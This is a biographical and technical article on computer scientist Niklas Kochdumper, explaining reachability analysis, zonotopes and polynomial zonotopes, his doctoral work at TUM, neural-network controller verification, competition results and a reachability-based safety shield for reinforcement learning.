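# Niklas Kochdumper: education, research and career

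## Education in Munich and what reachability analysis is

Niklas Kochdumper is a German computer scientist and control engineer. He develops methods for proving mathematically that a robot, vehicle or AI-based controller cannot enter a dangerous state. Since early 2026 he has been Professor of Spacecraft Control at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), where he also studied and earned his doctorate. The dates below come from his curriculum vitae and, for the latest posts, from his official TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Niklas Kochdumper*.

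| Years | Stage | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | Bachelor in Mechanical Engineering | TUM |
| 2015–2017 | Master in Robotics, Cognition, Intelligence | TUM, with an exchange semester at George Mason University, USA, in 2017 |
| 2018–2021 | Doctoral research with Matthias Althoff (degree in 2022) | TUM |
| 2021–2023 | Postdoctoral researcher with Stanley Bak | Stony Brook University, USA |
| 2024–2025 | Postdoctoral researcher with Eugene Asarin | Université Paris Cité |
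| 2025–2026 | Junior professor | Technische Hochschule Ingolstadt |
| since 2026 | Professor of Spacecraft Control | TUM |

In a 2026 TUM interview, *Appointment with... Niklas Kochdumper*, Kochdumper recalled that he wanted to study a technical subject from the start but did not know which, because cars, aerospace and robots all interested him. He chose mechanical engineering for its breadth and put off specialising until his master's degree. By then he was most interested in aerospace and in robotics with control engineering, and he enrolled in robotics.

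That degree, Robotics, Cognition, Intelligence, combines mechanical and electrical engineering with computer science. It was TUM's first robotics programme and was founded by the computer scientist Alois Knoll, according to *Robotics Education at TUM*, a page by the university's robotics institute, MIRMI. Through it, Kochdumper moved from mechanical engineering to computer science, the subject of his doctorate.

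### Althoff's group and the autonomous car

Kochdumper started his doctorate in 2018 under Matthias Althoff, whose group works on cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls mechanical or electrical parts. Althoff had earned his doctorate at TUM in 2010, then worked at Carnegie Mellon University and in Ilmenau, and returned to Munich as a professor in 2013, as TUM's *Prof. Dr. Matthias Althoff* records.

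The group's methods grew out of that 2010 doctorate, which dealt with self-driving cars. In *Reachability Analysis and its Application to the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Cars*, Althoff (2010) explained that a simulation can prove a car unsafe by producing a crash, but that simulations without a crash can't prove it safe. Starting positions, speeds and disturbances can take infinitely many values, and the combination that causes a crash may be one that nobody tried. Test driving has the same limitation. In *Looking into the Future*, an article in TUM's research magazine Faszination Forschung, Althoff said a car would have to drive about 440 million kilometres to show, with 95 per cent certainty, that it is as reliable as a human driver.

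Reachability analysis computes the set of everything that could happen instead of individual runs. Its usefulness depends on which behaviours it allows, as an example in Althoff's thesis shows. Two cars pass each other on a straight road. If the analysis allows the oncoming car every physically possible movement, the cars' reachable sets overlap and an everyday scene counts as unsafe. If both cars announce their planned paths, the sets don't overlap. Human drivers don't announce their paths, and a driver who means to cause a crash usually can, so for ordinary traffic Althoff estimated the probability of a crash for each path the autonomous car might plan. A yes-or-no proof makes sense when the behaviour of everything involved has known bounds. Most of Kochdumper's work aims at such proofs, so its guarantees hold only if those bounds are correct.

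### From a starting set to a proof

A state is the list of numbers that describes a system at one instant. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. A model, usually a differential equation, gives the rate at which the state changes. The analysis starts from a whole set of states, because nobody knows the position and speed of a real car exactly. The engineer also sets bounds on the disturbances, such as wind, and lets them vary in any way inside those bounds. The reachable set at time $t$ then contains every state in which the system can find itself at that time. Kochdumper (2022), in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, his doctoral thesis, defined it as

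$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, \xi(t, x_0, u(\cdot)) \mid x_0 \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ u(\tau) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } 0 \le \tau \le t \,\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}_0$ is the set of starting states and $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted disturbances. The symbol $\xi$ stands for the state at time $t$ of a system that started in $x_0$ and was subject to the disturbances $u$ until then.

Algorithms can compute the reachable set exactly only for a few special classes of system. For other systems, they compute an outer-approximation, a set that certainly contains the reachable set but may be larger. In each short time step, the algorithm moves the current set forward through the model, adds whatever the disturbances could contribute, and enlarges the result enough to cover the moments between steps. Finally, it compares the result with the unsafe sets, which contain the states the system must never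 enter, such as temperatures above the limit in a chemical reactor or positions where the car would touch another car.

If the outer-approximation and the unsafe set have no point in common, the system is safe, because the outer-approximation contains every state the system can reach. This check covers infinitely many possible runs at once, which simulation could not do. An overlap between the two sets proves neither that the system is safe nor that it is unsafe, because the shared points may be states the system can really reach or states that only the approximation added.

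An inner-approximation closes part of this gap. It is a set guaranteed to lie inside the reachable set, so the system can reach every state in it, and a single unsafe state there proves that the system can fail. *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), which Kochdumper wrote with Mark Wetzlinger, Stanley Bak and Althoff, uses both kinds of approximation. If the outer-approximation touches the unsafe region and the inner one does not, the result is undecided, and the only remedy is to compute both again more tightly. Even that may never settle the question if the true reachable set only just touches the unsafe region.

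How tight the sets are often depends on the algorithm's settings. Kochdumper sees this as the method's practical weakness, because choosing the settings usually takes an expert, and one of his main goals is to develop verifiers that tune themselves. He considers it an advantage that the method can run in real time, account for measurement errors, model errors and disturbances, and cope with changing surroundings.

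### Zonotopes

A set of states has infinitely many points, and a computer can store only finitely many numbers. Every algorithm of this kind therefore needs a set representation, a data format for sets. The one on which Althoff built his methods is the zonotope. It consists of a centre $c$ and some vectors $g_1, \dots, g_l$, the generators, and it contains every point of the form

$$c + \alpha_1 g_1 + \dots + \alpha_l g_l, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_i \le 1.$$

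Suppose a zonotope has the centre (4, 4) and the generators (2, 0) and (1, 2). Setting both factors to 1 gives the point (7, 6), and the other combinations of 1 and −1 give (3, 6), (5, 2) and (1, 2). These four points are the corners of a parallelogram, and factors between −1 and 1 fill in the rest. If the first number is a car's position in metres and the second is its speed in metres per second, the zonotope describes a car somewhere between 1 and 7 metres along the road, moving at 2 to 6 metres per second. Higher speeds tend to go with positions further ahead.

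After half a second, the new position is the old one plus half the speed, and the speed is unchanged. This map is linear, so applying it to the centre and each generator applies it to the whole set. The centre moves to (6, 4), the first generator stays (2, 0) and the second becomes (2, 2). If a gust of wind can also change the speed by up to 0.5 at the end of the step, adding a third generator, (0, 0.5), accounts for every possible gust. The furthest position in the new set is the centre's position plus the absolute values of the generators' first entries, 6 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 10. These few additions prove that no car in the set can have reached a wall at 12 metres at that moment.

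The analysis of linear systems relies mainly on the same two operations, the linear map and the addition of sets (the Minkowski sum). Both give exact results for zonotopes. In Kochdumper's comparison of formats, the computational effort of the Minkowski sum grows in proportion to the number of state variables for zonotopes, but exponentially for general polytopes (bodies with flat faces) stored by their faces. A zonotope in ten dimensions with 20 generators can be stored as 210 numbers, although it can have up to 335,920 faces. A cube in $n$ dimensions has $2^n$ corners, too many to list for large systems, but as a zonotope it needs only a centre and $n$ generators. With this format Althoff could already compute examples with up to 100 state variables.

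Each step adds the generators of the disturbance, so the list of generators keeps growing. From time to time the algorithm has to shorten the list by enclosing some of the generators in a box, which makes the set less accurate because the box includes points that were not there before. For example, the smallest upright box around the first parallelogram contains the state (1, 6), a car at 1 metre moving at 6 metres per second, but the parallelogram does not. An unsafe region near that corner would therefore set off a false alarm if the algorithm used the box.

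### Circuits and systems that switch

At TUM Kochdumper joined faveAC, a German Research Foundation (DFG) project on the formal verification of analogue circuits. The motive was similar to that behind the car work. According to TUM's *Formal Abstraction and Verification of Analog Circuits (faveAC)*, circuits control automated vehicles and surgical robots, a faulty circuit usually makes the whole machine fail, and designers check circuits mostly by long simulation, which is expensive and guarantees nothing. Methods for linear circuits scaled to larger designs, but failures usually come from nonlinear behaviour, according to the project page of the partner group, Goethe University Frankfurt's *Formal Abstraction and Verification of Analog Circuits (faveAC)*.

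The project approximated a transistor's nonlinear response with a chain of straight segments, adding enough margin around each segment to contain the true curve. Groups in Frankfurt and Hannover worked on producing such models automatically, while the Munich group worked on the reachability analysis that followed.

A hybrid system evolves continuously and also switches between modes, each with its own differential equation. A thermostat is a standard small example. The temperature follows one equation while the heater is on and another after it reaches an upper limit and the heater turns off. The states that trigger a switch form the guard set. A switch can also make the state jump, as when a bouncing ball reverses its speed on hitting the floor. Switching is simple to handle for a single run, but a reachable set arrives at the guard gradually, so part of it has switched while the rest has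 not. The algorithm must compute the intersection of the reachable set with the guard. The intersection of a zonotope with another set is generally not a zonotope, so the algorithm has to enclose it in a new set. This enclosure includes extra states, and the excess accumulates over many switches.

Kochdumper's main paper from the project addressed a different weakness, which all model-based proofs share. The proof is about the model, and the real circuit always behaves a little differently. In *Establishing Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Analog Circuits* (2020), Kochdumper, Tarraf and colleagues added uncertainty to piecewise-linear models until they enclosed every recorded behaviour of the real circuit. They presented this as the first automated method of generating such models for analogue circuits. It ties the proof to measurements, which is a real gain, but the model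 may not contain behaviour that the circuit never showed on the test bench.

The research has since moved towards AI. The DFG grant, which ran from 2016 to 2026, is now titled *Formal Verification of Analog AI Hardware (FAI)*, and its planned demonstrations include a medical circuit with 2,000 artificial neurons.

### Why curved sets are hard

One can also handle the nonlinear equation without splitting it up. Althoff's thesis replaced it over a short interval with a linear equation and treated the error as an extra disturbance, which keeps the result valid. But if the reachable set is large or the equation is strongly curved, the error term also becomes large, and the enclosure grows.

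Better error bounds cannot fully solve this, because the shape of the zonotope also contributes to the problem. Every zonotope is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear map keeps straight lines straight, so convex sets remain convex, but a nonlinear system can bend them. Suppose the starting states are the numbers from −1 to 1 and the system carries each number $x$ to the point $(x, x^2)$. The reachable set is an arc through (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Any convex set containing this arc must also contain (0, 1), the midpoint between its ends, which the system never reaches. If an obstacle were there, the system would be safe, but no convex set could be used to prove it, however precise the computation. A zonotope must also be symmetric about its centre, so it generally includes even more unreachable space, and the next time step starts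 from this enlarged set.

Splitting the starting set into small pieces helps, since a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. But halving a set along each of ten dimensions gives 1,024 pieces, each needing its own analysis, and every further dimension doubles the number. Kochdumper's doctorate centred on the polynomial zonotope, a format that can represent curved sets without splitting them because its factors may be multiplied together.

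## The doctorate, 2018 to 2022: new ways to represent sets

Althoff introduced polynomial zonotopes in 2013, five years before Kochdumper joined his group. In his thesis, *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kochdumper developed a much more compact way to store them and added operations that the original format lacked. He submitted it on 13 September 2021, and TUM's computer science faculty accepted it on 5 February 2022. Althoff and Jan Křetínský were the examiners, and Tobias Nipkow chaired the defence. Kochdumper took the oral examination on 24 February for the degree of Dr. rer. nat., the German doctorate in the natural sciences.

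### Sparse polynomial zonotopes

Where an ordinary zonotope scales each generator by a factor of its own, a polynomial zonotope can use a product of several factors, and the factors can carry exponents. The sparse version contains every point of the form

$$c + \sum_{i=1}^{h} \Big( \prod_{k=1}^{p} \alpha_k^{E_{k,i}} \Big)\, g_i + \sum_{j=1}^{q} \beta_j\, d_j, \qquad -1 \le \alpha_k, \beta_j \le 1.$$

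The $\alpha_k$ are the dependent factors. Each can appear in several terms, so changing one can change the contribution of several generators. Each $\beta_j$ is an independent factor, which scales only the generator $d_j$. The whole numbers $E_{k,i}$ form the exponent matrix, which has a row for each dependent factor and a column for each dependent generator.

An example from the thesis starts from the parallelogram with centre (4, 4) and generators (2, 0) and (1, 2), and adds two terms:

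$$\begin{pmatrix}4\\4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1 + \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}\alpha_1^3\alpha_2 + \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\beta_1, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 3\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last column of $E$ holds the exponents 3 and 1 of the product $\alpha_1^3\alpha_2$. Setting $\alpha_1 = -1$, $\alpha_2 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = -1$ gives the point (0, 4), and setting $\alpha_1 = 1$, $\alpha_2 = -1$ and $\beta_1 = -1$ gives (2, 0). The set is not convex, because it contains both points but not their midpoint, (1, 2). The second coordinate equals 2 only if $\alpha_2(1 + \alpha_1^3) = -1$. Since $\alpha_2$ is at least −1, $\alpha_1$ cannot be negative, so the first coordinate is at least 2. The point (1, 2) was a corner of the original parallelogram, but the product term moved the set away from it.

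Althoff's original format could describe such shapes too, but it stored a generator for every possible combination of the dependent factors up to a chosen degree, even those the set didn't need. For the one-dimensional set of all values of $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_{19} + \alpha_{20}^{10}$, the original format stores 30,045,015 generators and the sparse format stores 20. The sparse format also removes the need to fix a maximum degree in advance, which had forced the older algorithms to approximate any term above it. *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2019) had presented the new format before the thesis.

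The representation includes independent factors for speed, because computing with dependent generators is exact but slow. Independent generators are fast to handle but usually add some extra states. Kochdumper therefore keeps the long generators dependent and makes the short ones independent, so that the inexact computation affects only a small part of the set.

### Comparing the formats

Kochdumper judges a set representation by which sets it can express, how many numbers it needs to store a set, how fast the computing effort grows with the dimension, and under which operations it is closed. A format is closed under an operation if the result always fits the same format exactly. For example, boxes aligned with the coordinate axes are closed under intersection, but not under linear maps, which can rotate them out of alignment. If a result does not fit the format, the algorithm has to enclose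 it in a larger set that does.

The table below, a selection from his comparison, shows how the effort grows with the number $n$ of state variables. The convex hull of two sets is the smallest convex set that contains both. A quadratic map multiplies coordinates with one another, which is necessary when approximating a nonlinear equation by a polynomial.

| Format | Minkowski sum | Convex hull | Quadratic map | Intersection | Union |
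|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | $n$ | not closed | not closed | not closed | not closed |
| Polytopes stored by faces | exponential | more than polynomial | not closed | constant | not closed |
| Polytopes stored by corners | exponential | constant | not closed | more than polynomial | not closed |
| Taylor models | $n$ | $n^2$ | $n^4$ | not closed | not closed |
| Sparse polynomial zonotopes | $n$ | $n^2$ | $n^4$ | not closed | not closed |
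| Constrained polynomial zonotopes | $n$ | $n^2$ | $n^4$ | $n$ | $n$ |

The rows for Taylor models and sparse polynomial zonotopes are identical. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus a box that covers the error, and Kochdumper proves that the two formats can express exactly the same sets. However, a sparse polynomial zonotope keeps the leftover error in a zonotope, which usually fits more tightly than an axis-aligned box, and an algorithm can shorten its description without enlarging the set as much.

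The table also leaves out the work of merging redundant terms. Including it, the computational effort grows with $n^2 \log n$ for intersecting two constrained polynomial zonotopes and with $n^3 \log n$ for uniting them. Even when a format is closed under an operation, the exact result can take too long to compute, so Kochdumper uses a close enclosure instead for convex hulls and quadratic maps of sets with independent generators.

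### Intersection and union

A polynomial zonotope is always in one piece, because its factors range over a solid box and a small change in the factors moves the point only slightly. The union of two separate sets is therefore never a polynomial zonotope. The intersection of two polynomial zonotopes can also fail to be one. For example, the arc of points $(a, a^2)$ and the horizontal line segment of points $(b, \tfrac14)$ meet in two separate points.

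Constrained polynomial zonotopes solve this by adding polynomial equations that the factors must satisfy. To intersect two sets, Kochdumper takes the first and adds equations requiring a point in it to equal a point in the second. For the arc and the segment, these equations are $a = b$ and $a^2 = \tfrac14$, so $a$ must be $\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. These values give the two points where the curves meet.

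The union uses equations as a switch. Two new factors $s$ and $t$ must satisfy $st = 1$, and between −1 and 1 the only solutions are $s = t = 1$ and $s = t = -1$. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the constant terms of the two sets, the combined set starts from

$$\tfrac12(c_1 + c_2) + \tfrac12(c_1 - c_2)\,s,$$

which equals $c_1$ for $s = 1$ and $c_2$ for $s = -1$. A further equation sets all factors of the second set to zero in the first case, and all factors of the first set to zero in the second. Each position of the switch therefore reproduces one of the two sets exactly.

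Kochdumper describes this as the only format with an explicit formula for all the operations in the table. It can also express ellipsoids and every other common format except support functions, star sets and level sets. But the descriptions become long. Even uniting two sets with ten factors each and no equations of their own produces equations with more than 240 terms.

He tried the format on two problems that depend on intersections. One was estimating the state of a system from imprecise measurements, where the algorithm intersects the predicted states with those that fit the latest reading. In his numerical example, the estimator was fast enough to run in real time. The other was checking computer programs, where each if-statement restricts the possible values to those that meet its condition, and the sets of values from different branches must later be united.

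The thesis also contains a third format, the Z-representation of polytopes. Kochdumper proved that every bounded polytope is a polynomial zonotope in which no factor has an exponent above 1, and such a set needs less storage. For the convex hull of a 20-dimensional cube and one point outside it, storing the corners takes 20,971,540 numbers, storing the faces takes 1,617, and the Z-representation takes 901. The saving depends on the polytope being close to a zonotope. For general polytopes, the Z-representation is larger than the other two, and Kochdumper had no way to intersect two polytopes in this format without first converting them.

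### Linking each state to its start

Much of the benefit for reachability analysis comes from preserving the dependency between sets, which the table does not show. Over each short time interval, Althoff's algorithm for nonlinear systems replaces the differential equation with a polynomial plus a bound on the error. The linear and quadratic parts of that polynomial act on the same starting state, so their contributions are linked, but zonotopes lose this link.

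Kochdumper illustrates the effect with the equation $\dot{x} = -x + x^2$, starting states between −1 and 1, and a single step of one time unit. The factor $\alpha$ is the starting state. The linear part contributes $0.368\,\alpha$ and the quadratic part $0.632\,\alpha^2$. A zonotope cannot store $\alpha^2$, so the algorithm replaces it with a new, independent factor. The computed range of the sum is then −0.368 to 1, although the lower end would require $\alpha = -1$ and $\alpha^2 = 0$ at once. A sparse polynomial zonotope keeps the square and gives the exact range of the sum, −0.054 to 1. The algorithm still has to add the bound on the remaining error, which is considerable for such a long step. A system starting at −1 actually reaches about −0.23, which is outside the exact range of the sum.

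Kochdumper then proved that the connection lasts through the whole computation, a property he calls dependency preservation. The factor values that identify a starting state also identify a small region that is certain to contain the state the system reaches from there. His example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables, started from a box around (−1, 1) that extends 0.2 in each direction. After one second, the first coordinate of the computed set is

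$$0.73 + 0.25\,\alpha_1 + 0.26\,\alpha_2 - 0.04\,\alpha_1^2 + 0.05\,\beta_1.$$

The starting state (−0.9, 1.08) corresponds to $\alpha_1 = 0.5$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.4$. Inserting these values gives 0.949, plus or minus 0.05 for the independent factor, without running the reachability analysis again.

This can determine whether a method is usable in a self-driving car. One way to plan safely is to compute the reachable sets of many short manoeuvres in advance and join suitable ones together on the road. The advance computation must cover a range of starting states, which makes the sets large and a collision-free plan hard to find. Once the car has measured its actual state, a smaller set is enough. For a left turn lasting one second, recomputing the set from the measured state took 21.4 seconds, while extracting it from the stored set took 0.06 seconds.

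The extracted set can be looser than a newly computed one, because its error terms come from the analysis of the whole starting set and do not shrink when the car picks out a single state. The method also saves time only if the large set has already been computed, as it has for stored manoeuvres.

The speed-up varies with the task. Kochdumper searched for the largest set of starting states from which the oscillator provably met a safety requirement. The search took 0.13 seconds with extraction and 172 seconds when he ran a new reachability analysis for each candidate. Finding a run that made a simulated quadrocopter violate its height limit took 6.39 seconds instead of 37.8. Most of the remaining time went into searching for suitable disturbances with an existing tool, because his method supplied only the starting state. He also used the link to compute curved inner-approximations for nonlinear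 systems.

### Tests and the CORA toolbox

Kochdumper implemented all the methods from his thesis in CORA, the MATLAB toolbox from Althoff's group, and published runnable versions of the reachability experiments. Several of his test problems came from the 2019 ARCH competition, where developers of reachability tools compare their results on shared examples.

In one of them, a vehicle drivetrain with eleven state variables, the task was to prove that the engine torque stays at 59 newton metres or more from 1.5 seconds on. The proof took 15 seconds with sparse polynomial zonotopes, 93 seconds with Althoff's original format (limited to degree 2), and 221 seconds with zonotopes. The last two took longer because both had to split the reachable set into pieces before it was tight enough.

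The gain comes from not having to split the set. On the Van der Pol oscillator, where no format split the set, the sparse format was the slowest, taking 16.5 seconds compared with 9.3 for zonotopes. But it was the only one tight enough to confirm that the oscillator settles into a stable cycle.

Another example was a spacecraft docking with a space station. During the final approach, the spacecraft has to stay inside a cone in front of the station and keep its speed below 3.3 metres per minute, and it must not hit the station if it aborts. Kochdumper's method proved all of this in 10.1 seconds. In the competition, CORA with ordinary zonotopes had needed 11.8 seconds, and the four other tools between 18.7 and 295 seconds. The teams used different computers and programming languages, so the small lead over zonotopes means little.

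The most informative test for large systems was a model of interacting genes. The analysis took 6 seconds with 12 state variables and 122 seconds with 48, and the enclosure did not become less accurate as the number of variables grew.

### Limits and plans for further work

Most operations lengthen the description of a set. A quadratic map can turn 20 dependent generators into 440. The algorithm therefore repeatedly replaces the shortest generators with a simple zonotope, whose factors are independent. Each replacement removes part of the link to the starting states. Kochdumper considered these reduction methods good enough in his tests, but he wanted one that lengthens the remaining dependent generators to make up for those it removes, so that later steps could stay exact.

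The final safety check is also harder than it is for zonotopes. To find out whether a reachable set touches an unsafe set, his test narrows down the factor values that a common point would require. If no values remain, the sets are disjoint. If some remain, the sets may still be disjoint, because the test can fail to rule out values that do not lead to a common point. The test can therefore fail to prove safety even when the enclosure is tight enough to avoid the unsafe set.

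Testing whether one polynomial zonotope lies inside another takes even more computation. The available criterion generally works only for small boxes, so the algorithm has to split the inner set until the pieces are small enough, and the effort grows exponentially with the dimension. This restricts the test to systems with few state variables, although polynomial zonotopes are useful mainly because they can handle many. Kochdumper suggested converting the outer set into a polynomial level set, which describes a region by an inequality such as $x^2 + y^2 \le 1$. Containment would then be easy to check, but he did not have a formula for the conversion.

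His main plan for reachability analysis was to automate tuning, because he thought the need for experts kept the method from wide use in industry. In his proposal, the user would state how far the computed set may lie from the true one, and the algorithm would adjust its settings to match. This requires an algorithm that provably approaches the exact reachable set as the settings become finer, which is fairly easy to prove if the algorithm may split sets and much harder otherwise. An automatic verifier could then raise the precision until it had proved or disproved a requirement. He noted that it was unclear whether any algorithm can always decide requirements about the order of events, such as reaching one region before another.

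He also saw uses for constrained polynomial zonotopes in hybrid systems and neural networks. In hybrid systems, they could make the switch between modes exact by intersecting the reachable set of each time interval with the guard set and uniting the results. In neural networks, a common type of artificial neuron, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A set that contains both kinds of number has to be cut at zero and put back together, which takes an intersection and a union. The format's ability to enclose strongly nonlinear maps would help with other neurons, which apply smooth curves such as the hyperbolic tangent.

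## Stony Brook, 2021 to 2023: neural networks and learned controllers

In 2021 Kochdumper moved to Stony Brook University in New York State to work with Stanley Bak, a computer scientist who develops software for verifying neural networks. He kept working with Althoff in Munich, who co-authored both main papers from this period. The European Research Council and the research offices of the US Air Force and Navy supported both papers.

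The two papers apply methods from his doctorate to neural network controllers, which take the state of a machine as input and return an action, such as a steering angle. No one writes a network's rules by hand, so they can't be checked by reading them. The first paper shows how to prove that a system with a trained network is safe. The second leaves the network unverified and corrects its unsafe actions while the system is running.

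### Sending a set through a network

Each neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies an activation function, such as the ReLU. The weighted sum is a linear map, which polynomial zonotopes handle exactly, so only the activation function causes difficulty. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can in principle compute the exact result by splitting the set at every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative and treating each piece separately. But each such neuron can double the number of pieces, so 50 neurons can produce more than a quadrillion.

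Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, instead replaced each activation function with a quadratic polynomial plus a bound on the error. The algorithm first computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ for the neuron's input. If both have the same sign, the ReLU is a straight line on that range and needs no approximation. Otherwise the algorithm can use the parabola

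$$g(x) = \frac{u\,(x-l)^2}{(u-l)^2},$$

which starts flat at zero for $x = l$ and reaches the correct value $u$ for $x = u$. For inputs between −1 and 1, this is $0.25x^2 + 0.5x + 0.25$. The parabola is never below the ReLU, and the gap is largest at $x = 0$, where the ReLU gives 0 and the parabola 0.25. The true output therefore lies in a band 0.25 high. The usual linear approximation, $0.5x + 0.25$, can be wrong by 0.25 in either direction, so its band is 0.5 high.

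The parabola loses this advantage when the range is lopsided. For inputs between −1 and 9, the parabola's band is about 1.87 high, while the straight line's is 0.9. The algorithm can try several approximations for each neuron and keep the one with the smallest error. For neurons with a smooth S-shaped curve (sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent), fitting a parabola to sample points usually works best.

A parabola also preserves more of the set's shape than a straight line does. Suppose one ReLU neuron receives a number $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, a second receives $-\alpha$, and the next layer adds their outputs. The sum is $|\alpha|$, and the points $(\alpha, |\alpha|)$ form a V. Any convex set that contains the V must also contain (0, 1), the midpoint between its tips. With the two parabolas, the computed sum lies between $0.5\alpha^2$ and $0.5\alpha^2 + 0.5$. It is at most 0.5 at $\alpha = 0$,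 so the enclosure excludes (0, 1). With straight lines, the two slopes cancel, so the computed sum ranges from 0 to 1 for every $\alpha$.

The drawback is again a longer description, which grows with every layer. For deep networks, Kochdumper and colleagues recommended shortening the description after each layer or using straight lines in some layers. They left choosing those layers automatically to future research.

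### Closed-loop verification

A digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action constant in between. In each interval, the algorithm first passes the current reachable set through the network to get the set of possible actions. It then adds these actions to the states as extra variables and computes the reachable set up to the next reading.

The states and actions share factors, so the algorithm keeps track of which action belongs to which state. For example, a car may have drifted left or right, and the network steers it back to the middle. Without this link between states and actions, the analysis must also consider a car on the left that steers further left, so the reachable set grows even though the controller works.

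The table shows some of the computation times from 2022, in seconds. Each task was to prove that the system reaches a goal or avoids an unsafe region.

| Controlled system | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle model of a car | ReLU | 3 | JuliaReach 93, Sherlock 526 |
| Cart with a rotating weight | ReLU | 13 | Sherlock 30, JuliaReach 2,040 |
| Airplane | ReLU | 7 | JuliaReach 29, Sherlock failed |
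| Adaptive cruise control | ReLU | 2 | JuliaReach 1, Sherlock 4 |
| Adaptive cruise control | hyperbolic tangent | 2 | POLAR 312, Verisig 2.0 1,512, two others failed |
| B2, a small test system | hyperbolic tangent | failed | POLAR 3, three others failed |

The new method was the fastest on most of the problems, often by a factor of ten or more, but it failed on B2, which POLAR solved in 3 seconds. Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from earlier publications, and not always from a tool's own. Sherlock's times, for example, came from the paper on JuliaReach's method. They said they chose results for which the developers had tuned the settings themselves. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but nobody ran all the tools on the same computer.

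The yearly ARCH competition later compared the tools on equal hardware. In its 2026 edition, CORA still used polynomial zonotopes for neural network controllers. According to *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), JuliaReach verified the unicycle in 7.1 seconds, CORA in 8.0 and CROWN-Reach, a newer tool, in 10.5, so the wide lead of 2022 on this problem is gone. On a quadrotor with twelve state variables, CORA took 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach 3,466, while JuliaReach could not complete the proof. On a double pendulum, CORA reached no verdict, while the other two proved safety.

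The competition does not rank the tools. It shows that the systems they can verify are still small. None of its controllers has more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. No tool could verify the full version of a spacecraft docking problem, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. In CORA's analysis, the reachable set grew uncontrollably, although the simulated flights looked stable.

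### Networks on their own

The same method can check a network without a physical system attached, for example to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter its classification. Kochdumper and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. They selected five of the benchmark's 186 cases, ran their method on the same machine as an earlier competition, and compared it with 13 tools. Their method was the fastest in one case, taking 0.31 seconds, but Bak's program nnenum was two to six times as fast in the other four. With so few cases, the test shows little more than that the method can compete on some problems.

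Later competitions suggest that curved sets matter less for stand-alone networks. In the 2026 contest for such networks, CORA came sixth of 13 tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The Munich team ran CORA with ordinary zonotopes, which a graphics processor can propagate through a network in large batches, and compensated for the looser sets by splitting them. α,β-CROWN, which computes linear bounds on the outputs and also relies on splitting, came first. Bak's group came second with vibecheck, a new verifier it wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and eleventh with nnenum.

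### The safety shield

Engineers verify a finished network and have to repeat the check whenever the network changes. Verification is therefore poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which a controller, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent has to try actions before anyone knows whether they are safe. Engineers usually subtract points for dangerous behaviour, which makes it rarer but does not guarantee that the agent will avoid it.

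*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes a safety shield between the agent and the machine. Kochdumper, Hanna Krasowski and Xiao Wang contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Bak and Althoff. TUM lists it among five selected publications on Kochdumper's profile.

The shield first computes the reachable set for all available actions at once, over a short planning horizon. Because the method preserves dependencies, the factors that identify an action also identify the states it leads to. Wherever the reachable set touches an obstacle, the shield derives inequalities that the factors must satisfy to avoid it. If the agent's proposed action satisfies these inequalities, it passes unchanged. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with the nearest action that does, a step known as action projection. The shield chooses the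 nearest action because a very different one could keep the agent from completing its task.

The paper illustrates this with a system that has two state variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two control inputs,

$$u_1 = -0.5 + 0.5\,\alpha_1, \qquad u_2 = 1 + \alpha_2.$$

The system starts at (0, 0). After one second, its state is

$$x_1 = 3.4 + 0.1\,\beta_1 + 0.34\,\alpha_1 + (0.25 - 0.49\,\alpha_1)\,\alpha_2 + 0.25\,(1 + \alpha_2)\,\alpha_1^2,$$
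$$x_2 = 1.2 + 0.5\,\alpha_1 - 0.5\,\alpha_2 + 0.5\,\alpha_1\alpha_2.$$

The independent factor $\beta_1$ covers the disturbance and the approximation error. A state is unsafe if both $4x_1 + x_2 \ge 14$ and $x_1 + 4x_2 \ge 8$, so it is enough to violate one of these conditions. To violate the second for every possible disturbance, the shield inserts the formulas for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and sets $\beta_1$ to its worst value, 1. This gives

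$$0.25\,(1 + \alpha_2)\,\alpha_1^2 + (2.34 + 1.51\,\alpha_2)\,\alpha_1 - 1.75\,\alpha_2 \le -0.3.$$

The agent proposes the factors (0.3, 0), which make the left side about 0.72. The action is unsafe because it does not violate the first condition either. Using the nearest safe factors, about (0.01, 0.19), changes the control inputs from (−0.35, 1) to about (−0.49, 1.19). The paper gives the rounded solution (0.04, 0.2), but with these numbers the left side is −0.24, which does not meet the limit. The values here come from solving the problem again with the printed coefficients.

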